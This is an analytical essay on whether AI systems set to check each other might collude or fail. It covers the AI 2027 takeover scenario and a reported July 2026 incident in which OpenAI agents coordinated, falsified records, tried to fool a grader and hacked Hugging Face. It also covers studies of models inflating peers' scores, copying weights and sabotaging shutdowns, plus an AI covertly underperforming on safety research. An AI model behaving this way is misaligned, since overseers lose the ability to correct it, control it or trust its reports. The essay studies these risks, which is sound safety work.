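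Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining between AIs could fail disastrously even if each AI did what its developer wanted. Developers could prevent this by making their separate systems compatible or by building one system together. He doesn't think people can safely leave the problem to the AIs.

### The deal in AI 2027

The best-known story of such a deal is in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. An American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, are racing to build superintelligence. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. In early 2028, DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, infers what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against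 people.

Each AI then persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons. After an arms race, the AIs propose peace in 2029. Under the deal, a successor they design together, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs, though the public believes it will look after America, China and everyone else. It waits until its position is secure, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

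The story depends on several steps that it assumes:

| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Agent-4 comes to understand its own workings and builds Agent-5 to serve it, in about two months | An AI can solve alignment for itself, and quickly |
| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to work together | They can find terms and keep to them before any successor exists |
| They design Consensus-1 together | DeepCent-2 can check the work of a more capable partner |
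| Consensus-1 replaces the old AIs | Each side can tell that the other is really making the switch |
| Consensus-1 serves both sets of goals | The AIs can combine their goals without a serious mistake |

*AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody can design such a successor today, but expects it to become easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligent systems. In the story, Agent-4 also turns much of its own weights into readable code. This would remove one of the obstacles to AIs reading each other, but it is another large assumption.

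In the scenario, both sides gradually switch their machines to the new AI and watch each other do it. Cheating gets riskier as the switch proceeds. If one side cheats when the switch is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that already run the new AI, as well as all of its rival's machines. Later, when most machines run the new AI, they will hunt for any data centres that either side has hidden.

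This protects the deal once the switch is well under way, but the AIs first have to get through the year or so between their agreement and the replacement. In *AI 2027*, America's AIs were already speeding up research 25-fold in August 2027, against tenfold for China's, and DeepCent's lag grew from two months to three by November. Such a rapid shift in power ought to worry the weaker side. DeepCent-2 might do better to expose Agent-5 while people can still switch it off. That would be risky, since people might investigate DeepCent-2 next, but the story never shows it weighing this option against keeping the deal.

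Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the deal implausible mainly because DeepCent-2 couldn't check the successor. He compares DeepCent-2 to a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one. To make up for the risk of being cheated, it might demand more than Agent-5 was willing to give. He also doubts that the AIs could extract their values from the rest of their networks and combine them before people became suspicious. He guesses that Agent-4 had about a 7% chance of solving alignment well enough in a month, and a 21% chance of believing that it had. The second figure matters too, because an AI that wrongly believed it had solved alignment could still go ahead with a successor.

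He suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight has a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control, and otherwise destroys both. They could instead draw lots, with an 80% chance for Agent-5 and 20% for DeepCent-2, and delete the loser. This would double each AI's chances. But the loser would have a strong reason to hide a copy of itself, and no stronger party exists to make sure it's gone. The lottery avoids merging two sets of values, but it has the same commitment problem.

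Consensus-1 appears again in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, where the deal looks harder. Two misaligned AIs and a third that is aligned with people agree to divide the universe beyond Earth, with half going to one misaligned AI and a quarter to each of the other two AIs. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, people have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and accept extensive surveillance. Even after Consensus-1 takes over, its designers aren't entirely confident that it will honour their agreement.

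The scenario's author writes that he first tried an ending without Consensus-1, but it ran into problems. He thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model.

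## The July 2026 incident in which isolated agents organised themselves

The deals in these scenarios are fictional, but in July 2026 about 1,200 real AI agents organised themselves against their developer's wishes. OpenAI had given them a hacking test and meant each of them to work alone. Instead, they found each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

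Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published one as a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is by Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and had one of the models involved do most of the reading. OpenAI didn't pay them but could remove non-public details from their report. They say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it.

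### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software and one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to get a secret piece of data, the "flag", and submit it as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198.

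OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a message asking any agent that found the file to upload it. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded a shared system, which went down. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which erased the board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The company says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the board or how much it mattered.

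The next day, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded that the task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same infrastructure, and it left a short message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and they could have passed by submitting these flags. But some had read the published paper about the test, and they believed that the grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but most of what the group did over the following days was an attempt to fool it. Some agents tried to make the tasks easier, some tried to interfere with the grader, and others worked on falsifying the record of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts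 contain falsified entries, though all those that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. They ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied some private data. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were looking for information about the grader and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 aimed to help the others.

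Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the attack's leading coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The company made the break-in public three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Agents meanwhile continued to break into OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters. An alert that day finally led the company to them. The same day, agents built on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to a shared system, though the two groups had made no agreement with each other.

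### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first request for help, another agent appeared with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. This successor became the group's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

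It was never in full control, though. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took charge of the attack. It hadn't made Hugging Face a priority, and it seems to have lost interest when the break-in turned up nothing it could use. The group's most harmful action began when one agent asked whether anybody had a login.

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing shared work. They used HOLD and STOP to tell others to wait, VETO to block a plan, and "owner" for the only agent allowed to change a particular thing. In one team, one agent's file disappeared, and the owner didn't answer. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it after coming back.

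The rules often failed. One agent said it would carry out a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Others ignored holds or overwrote each other's work, and some of these disputes turned into open conflict.

New habits spread largely through imitation. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, and others copied it. Agents also understood messages that should have been too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because most of the agents were instances of the same model with similar tasks. This fits the experiments in which copies of a model coordinated well without communicating, and it means a person reading the board would have understood less of it than the agents did.

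On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Anyone could post under any name, so the agents began to use digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys within two and a half hours, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. One agent planned to sign only high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements. At least one other seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

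Two AIs that wanted to make a deal could also use signatures to prove which of them made a promise, but a signature wouldn't give either AI a reason to keep its promise.

### Agents that put their own task at risk

Some of the group's experiments needed a volunteer to fail, for example by breaking its own task beyond repair or ending its run early, so that the others could observe what happened next. The main organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent wrote in its private reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go", and it appears to have gone ahead.

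This was less selfless than it sounds. Several of the volunteers had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and believed the grader would fail them whatever they did. One with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to stop. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments also prepared to run it, but dropped it after deciding that the risk to its own task outweighed what the others would learn.

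The loss from failure, c in the reviewer's calculation, was close to zero for these volunteers. A company might accidentally put an AI reviewer in the same position, for instance by letting it learn that it will be replaced next week.

Even so, self-interest doesn't explain everything. Agents shared discoveries that were of no use to their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents using the others' work without contributing. Explicit trades, in which one agent offered to do something if the other did the same, were rare.

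### Some agents refused, but none told a person

The agents knew that they weren't supposed to attack Hugging Face. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking the company was part of the test. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent, which had gained access to an email account, wanted to send a polite request to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. One agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected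 seems to have been the one that had found the Hugging Face logins.

Agents could also drop their scruples quickly. One agent paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person or considered doing so. They found none that tried, and between three and six that briefly considered it. One decided that reporting wasn't its task. Others noted that there was no user to tell, but didn't look for another way to reach someone. Some treated the message board as the authority to report to, including one that asked the board for urgent containment after it noticed an exposed key.

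This weakens the hope that a large group of AIs will include at least one informer. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none of them did would have been about 1 in 1,100. Either each agent's chance was much smaller or their choices were strongly correlated. Both are plausible because most of the agents were copies and so, in Drexler's terms, lacked different origins.

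But nobody had asked these agents to watch each other, and they had no obvious way to report what they saw. An AI that reviews code is asked to report problems and has a way to do so. The incident is therefore better evidence of what AIs do when nobody has asked for a report than of whether an appointed reviewer would stay silent. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't count on agents to report problems outside their assignment.

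### How much it says about AIs with opposed goals

All the agents wanted to pass the same test, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. A trick that worked for one would probably work for hundreds, and sharing it took very little effort. The agents had no gains to divide and no reason to expect betrayal once they had succeeded. A writer and a reviewer with different goals would face both problems. The incident therefore shows that AI agents can find each other, communicate and divide up work on a large scale without permission, but not that two AIs with conflicting goals can make a deal or keep it.

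The group wasn't very diverse either. Copies of one internal research model made up 95% of the agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The Sol agents played a small part. One repeated an exploit against Hugging Face, and others copied private data. This is some evidence that running on a different model won't necessarily keep an agent out of such a group, but both models came from the same developer and had the same task.

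Training probably made cooperation more likely. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and part of that training took place while the earlier message board was available. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began when agents generalised from legitimate teamwork, in which they use an official tool to talk to each other.

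This weakens the incident as evidence that AIs will work out for themselves that they should cooperate, since these agents may have been doing what had earned them rewards before. But it isn't very reassuring for a company that uses AIs to check other AIs, because developers want agents that work well in teams, and the model that reviews the code may have had the same training in teamwork as the model that writes it.

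The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure dropped more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get.

The group also failed to achieve its main aim. By 13 July it still had no general way to fool the grader, and none of its agents had found out that the check they were worried about wasn't there. The agents also made confident predictions about when their machines would restart, based on very little data, and were repeatedly wrong. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But they think the group did things that no single agent of similar ability could have done, such as learning what happened after an agent had submitted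 its answer and stopped running.

### Half of the way to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming assessment than the one in the joint report. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her view that the incident was far more severe than she had expected and feels like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was making a comparison, not estimating a probability, and her baseline was the cheating that people knew about six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. Since then, agents had begun to cheat in much larger groups, with more ambitious plans and more effort to hide what they had done.

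She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within about six months. The hidden group could then recruit newer models and tamper with the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing on secure testing environments alone a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. If she's right, adding AI reviewers could make things worse, since each one would be another possible recruit.

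The 50% is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. One large step, deceiving people, was almost entirely missing in July. The agents put enormous effort into deceiving an automated grader, but rarely seemed to care whether people found out. A group that wanted to keep control of a company would have to deceive its staff for months. Cotra accepts that these agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had been worried about people instead of the grader.

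Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He would like to read about it in the dry style of a crash investigation, and he agrees with Anil Seth that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the agents sound too human when he wrote that they would "strategically sacrifice themselves". The agents did use the word "sacrifice" themselves, although that doesn't tell us much about what was going on inside them. The systems and alignment explanations are compatible, because better isolation would have prevented the attack without changing what the agents were trying to do.

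ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, argues that the models remained corrigible, meaning that they still accepted correction, and passes on another writer's expectation that developers will fix each new form of cheating as it appears. There is something to this. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the agents just waited, or told the board that the route was closed. But agents were also breaking further into OpenAI's systems that same week, so their acceptance of correction had clear limits. ndurner also grants that cheating on tests is exactly where a less corrigible successor would hide.

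Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", but that people would look back on the incident as an inflection point. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its summary, but in its technical report described it as an "outlier scenario" that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

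### The agents on the German wiki

Nine days after OpenAI described the incident as an outlier, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) announced that they had found another group of agents. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were taking a timed test in which they looked up the answers to a series of questions on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them.

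The first posts, from 24 May, were lists of useful links. In mid-June, activity jumped and the agents began to message each other directly, pool their answers and share ways around their restrictions. One agent posted a workaround, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked. When an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting the agents' pages, it made a backup where it would last longer.

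Von Arx and colleagues think this was a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two were unrelated. If so, the behaviour doesn't depend on a hacking test, or on one agent that happened to ask for help on 8 July. The researchers could see only what the agents posted, not their private reasoning, so they know much less about these agents' motives. Like the agents in the July incident, these agents shared an interest in passing a test, so their behaviour is no better evidence of how AIs with opposed goals would act.

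Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents almost completely stopped posting the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the wiki and stepped in. OpenAI's August report didn't mention the wiki, and the company says it wouldn't have belonged in the report. After the discovery, volunteers searched for other sites like it. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes sites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, posted messages or shared data without authorisation.

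Other developers have had similar problems. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 5 August that models from both companies had behaved deceptively and done harmful things during its tests. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. A company that buys its reviewer from a different developer therefore can't assume that the reviewer will behave better than the model it checks. However, models from two developers misbehaving together would go beyond what these reports describe.

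### How OpenAI and governments responded

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' private reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. In the July incident, one agent took another agent's GO for permission.

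Politicians were less satisfied with how much the company had disclosed. After the wiki discovery, one US lawmaker promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering questions from the European Union. Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of them, Ted Lieu, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example of a model that had "gone rogue".

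*OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an early September entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the EU is investigating. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so this is weaker evidence of an official inquiry than a statement from the European Commission would be.

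## How a checking AI can fail without any deal

An AI assigned to check another AI can fail even if the two never make a deal. It may not want the other AI switched off, or it may give in to the other AI because it needs its help. It may also make the same mistakes as the AI it checks, or check badly without telling anyone.

### Agents that won't switch off a partner

A bad report from a reviewing AI can lead a company to retire the AI it reviewed. Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford tested agents in a similar position, where they had to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which cites the German newspaper Bild, the agents tried to prevent the other system's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. Some tampered with the shutdown procedure or deleted important files,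 and some discussed how to do this without setting off a warning.

Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more permanent. An average like 38.3% therefore depends on the mix of cases, and would probably have been higher in a study with more permanent deletions. Some agents gave ethical reasons or claimed a right to self-defence. One said the shutdown would be comparable to murder if it destroyed data tied to the other system's context, memory or identity.

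The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), an interview with Thilo Hagendorff, whose team did the study, is about AI agents sabotaging their own shutdown. Sabotage of another AI's shutdown is a harder problem for a company that uses AIs to check each other, because the saboteur has nothing obvious to gain and may do it even if the other AI's goals conflict with its own.

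A team led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, found similar behaviour earlier in the year and called it "peer-preservation". *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments on eight models: GPT 5.2, two Gemini 3 models, two Claude 4.5 models, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to.

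*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the set-up in detail. Each model worked as an agent for a fictional company and could read a file of its own memories. The file described 47 rounds of games in which players can trust or exploit each other, which the model had played with a second agent over the past four weeks. It gave the second agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on how cooperative that agent had been. The model then received one of six tasks unrelated to the games.

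| Task | What happens if the model does it properly | What counts as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's financial results | The peer gets a C, which means shutdown | Giving a better grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers | The peer falls below the pass mark and the company shuts it down | Inflating the score |
| The same, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Turning the shutdown off |
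| Score the peer and carry out the shutdown, with or without monitoring | The model shuts the peer down | Avoiding the shutdown more often when unmonitored |
| Move recent files off an old server | The company deletes the peer's weights, which are too old to qualify | Copying the weights to safety |
| Delete the files on a server | The peer's weights disappear | Copying them first |

Models sometimes give generous marks for other reasons, so the researchers also ran the grading tasks without mentioning a shutdown and subtracted the rate of inflated scores in those runs. If a model inflated 30% of scores when a shutdown was at stake and 10% when it wasn't, only the difference of 20 percentage points would count.

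The highest rates reached 99%, though this was not typical. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

The first two tasks are close to a reviewing AI's normal work, and inflating a score takes no special access. A company that reads only the final score would learn only that the checked AI had passed.

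### Role-play, ethical concern or the wording of the prompt

The models might be imitating people. Human writing is full of characters who protect their friends, and Hagendorff's team thinks its agents were reproducing behaviour and arguments from their training data. Song's team also considers this explanation, along with a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, objects to describing the models in human terms. He prefers the view that "models are just doing weird things", which people should try to understand better (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026).

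The memory file gives the sceptics some support. The researchers told the model to read it, and it contains little besides the history with the other agent. A model that has learned from millions of stories may take this as a hint that the friendship is about to matter. In the standard prompt, the researchers also told the model that it couldn't ask for clarification and didn't need permission, whereas an employee who had doubts about deleting a colleague's work would probably ask the boss.

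Song's team responded to several of these objections in the follow-up. They removed the part of the prompt that encouraged independent action, replaced the fictional company with the models' real developers, and replaced the games with four weeks of small talk about things like the weather and astronomy. They also tested peers from other model families and added explicit instructions, such as not to transfer any files. They still conclude that frontier models resist the shutdown of other models against users' instructions.

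The behaviour also appeared outside the laboratory's own software, when the team ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 in two ordinary programming tools with working servers. The servers held a fake weight file, and in 16 runs the agents found that it was almost entirely zeros. In two of those runs, they also found the program that faked the file's size. The team saw no major change in behaviour as a result, which is some evidence against role-play, although an agent that suspects a test might still play along with it.

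Prompt wording has a large effect on a related behaviour, in which models resist their own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown and where in the prompt that instruction appeared. Oddly, models followed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Fortune (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that traced earlier self-preservation results largely to prompt wording. Better wording helps, but a company can't rely on it alone, because some models in the thirteen-model study still interfered up to 97% of the time when explicitly told not to.

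The models may instead be careful with things that are hard to replace. Song's team tested this by comparing how often a model rescued the peer's weights and a database of customer transactions, after telling the model that the company no longer needed either. If the model rescued the database just as often, its behavior would mostly reflect caution about valuable files rather than loyalty to the peer.

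*SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation in agents that use tools, suggests that this kind of caution is common. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%), and none of those defending the tool mentioned what would happen to themselves.

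Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the runs in which they resisted, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When the researchers lowered the stakes, the share of all runs in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share citing the task stayed at 12%. *SurvAIval* warns that stated reasons don't establish an agent's real motives. But the behaviour changed roughly as one would expect if the reasons were genuine, which is better evidence than the reasons alone.

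Concern about irreversible loss also fits the Stuttgart and Oxford result that agents sabotaged final shutdowns more often. It fits less well with the inflated grades, because a model worried about losing a peer could give an honest C and add a note asking the company to keep a backup. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closer to that in the first Berkeley study, where, according to Fortune, it refused openly and gave ethical reasons. An open refusal also leaves the peer unchecked, but the company knows and can give the job to somebody else.

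Probably more than one of these explanations is right, and the mix may differ between models. Song's team also made models choose between saving the peer's weights and saving a human partner's research data or personal documents, when both partners had a trust score of 9.5. In some runs, models avoided the choice by making room for both files, and in one of these Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete the company's archive of customer transactions. This behaviour looks more like an agent trying to please everyone in the scenario than one siding with AIs against people.

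The reviewer's motive for keeping quiet may not matter much to the company. In the reviewer's original calculation, a report was worth 10 to it, and a failed plot that people discovered was worth −20. Suppose the reviewer also dislikes the writer's shutdown, which is worth −15 to it. A report is then worth −5. Even if the writer has promised it nothing, the reviewer does better by keeping quiet whenever the plot has more than a 75% chance of success. The writer doesn't have to make an offer or be trustworthy, so the commitment problem doesn't protect people here.

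### Giving way to other agents

A checking AI often needs something from the AI it checks. An AI reviewing code might need an explanation of a confusing change, or a test result that only the AI that wrote the code can produce. If the writer offers to help only after the reviewer drops a warning, a reviewer whose main goal is to finish its task may agree.

A preliminary test looked at how agents respond to pressure from other AIs. Each agent held a secret and could look for help on a forum. Agents posted the secret in 2% of runs on an ordinary forum and in 15% of runs on a forum where other AIs set conditions for helping. Some models almost never gave the secret away on either forum, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular model behaves.

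Even a small chance of giving up a secret adds up for an agent that works all day. If visits to a forum were independent, an agent with a 2% chance of giving up a secret on each visit would have about a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 visits. At 15% per visit, the chance would be about 96%. Real visits aren't independent, since a model that refuses once will probably refuse again in the same situation. But a company has to worry about the worst model it uses, not only the average.

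Hintze's *Wenn KI-Agenten unter Druck geraten, verraten sie sogar ihre geheimen Zugangsdaten* describes the same weakness in agents that hold passwords and access keys. Others could get the agents to pass these on and to run code from untrustworthy sources, even though their instructions expressly forbade it. An agent that gives up its keys this way has followed a request from someone with no authority over it instead of its instructions, but it hasn't formed an alliance with anyone.

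Wijk and colleagues think something similar may have happened in the July incident, with agents treating requests and assignments on the message board as instructions. Language models can easily make this mistake because commands from their developer and commands from a stranger both reach them as text. A reviewer is especially exposed because it has to read whatever the writer produces, and the writer is the agent it should be least willing to obey.

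Emergence AI, a company that develops AI for businesses, has reported outright collusion between AI agents. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) describes the company's eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Such a finding would alarm the market the company works in, so outside researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on it. Eight simulations can show that such behaviour is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it happens. Even if the agents had misbehaved in all eight, a true rate of 70% would produce that result about 6% of the time. The word "collude" may also cover too much, since an agent that gives in to another agent's persistent pressure and one that plans a joint scheme can leave similar records.

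### Shared blind spots

Two AIs can also let a flaw through because they go wrong in the same cases, so the second doesn't catch what the first misses. This is called *correlated failure*.

Suppose an AI writes code with 1,000 flaws, then rereads it and finds 900. A second AI reviewing the same code alone would also find 900. If the two AIs make their mistakes independently, the reviewer misses 10% of the 100 flaws that the writer left, so ten get through. But many more get through if the same things confuse both AIs.

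| Reviewer | Flaws it would miss alone | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the writer | 100 | 10 |
| Related to the writer | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong in exactly the same cases | 100 | 100 |
| Weaker, but independent | 200 | 20 |

The first three reviewers would score the same on a code review test, so a company choosing by test scores couldn't tell them apart. The weaker reviewer would score lower, yet it leaves only a third as many flaws as the related reviewer.

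If both AIs miss a share m of flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

In the second row, each AI misses 10% of flaws (m = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.56. About 6% of flaws then get past both AIs, six times the rate for independent reviewers. If each AI improves until it misses only 1% of flaws and the correlation stays the same, about 0.56% get past both. That is far fewer flaws, but 56 times the rate for independent reviewers who each miss 1%. So as the AIs improve, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from what they have in common.

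*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models make the same mistakes, across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Matching errors are particularly bad for a check because the reviewer confirms the mistake, while a different wrong answer would at least reveal a disagreement.

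Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors. But Kim and colleagues also found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even across different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a similarity measure that corrects for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. If the trend has continued, using a reviewer from another developer removes less of the overlap in errors than it used to.

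Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Mistakes that a grader would make itself probably look right to it. So a checking AI can favour the AI it checks without recognising it or caring what happens to it.

A strong model that prefers its own answers will often be correct, which partly explains this bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where there is a right answer. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own work was justified. But when a stronger model had got a question wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own wrong answer. Having the judge reason at length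 before deciding reduced this problem.

The studies measured honest mistakes, but a misaligned writer can also exploit shared blind spots. A writer trying to hide a weakness from a copy of itself can estimate whether the copy would notice by considering whether it would notice the weakness itself. This doesn't require the copy's cooperation, so it could work even if the copy is entirely loyal to the company.

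### Poor work done quietly

A checking AI may also fail to do a job it is capable of doing. Developers increasingly use AIs for safety research, including building the monitors and tests that will check other AIs. If an AI deliberately does this work badly, it weakens those checks even when it has no other role in them.

OpenAI reported a case of this in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes dropped working solutions or claimed nonexistent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. It didn't disclose that it was holding back.

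Nobody could have seen this behaviour from a single task. Astra failed 84% of the items even when it was presumably trying, so one more failure is almost no evidence that it wasn't. If the items were independent, a company would need roughly 500 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between completion rates of 10% and 16%. It would also need matched tasks, which ordinary work doesn't supply. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

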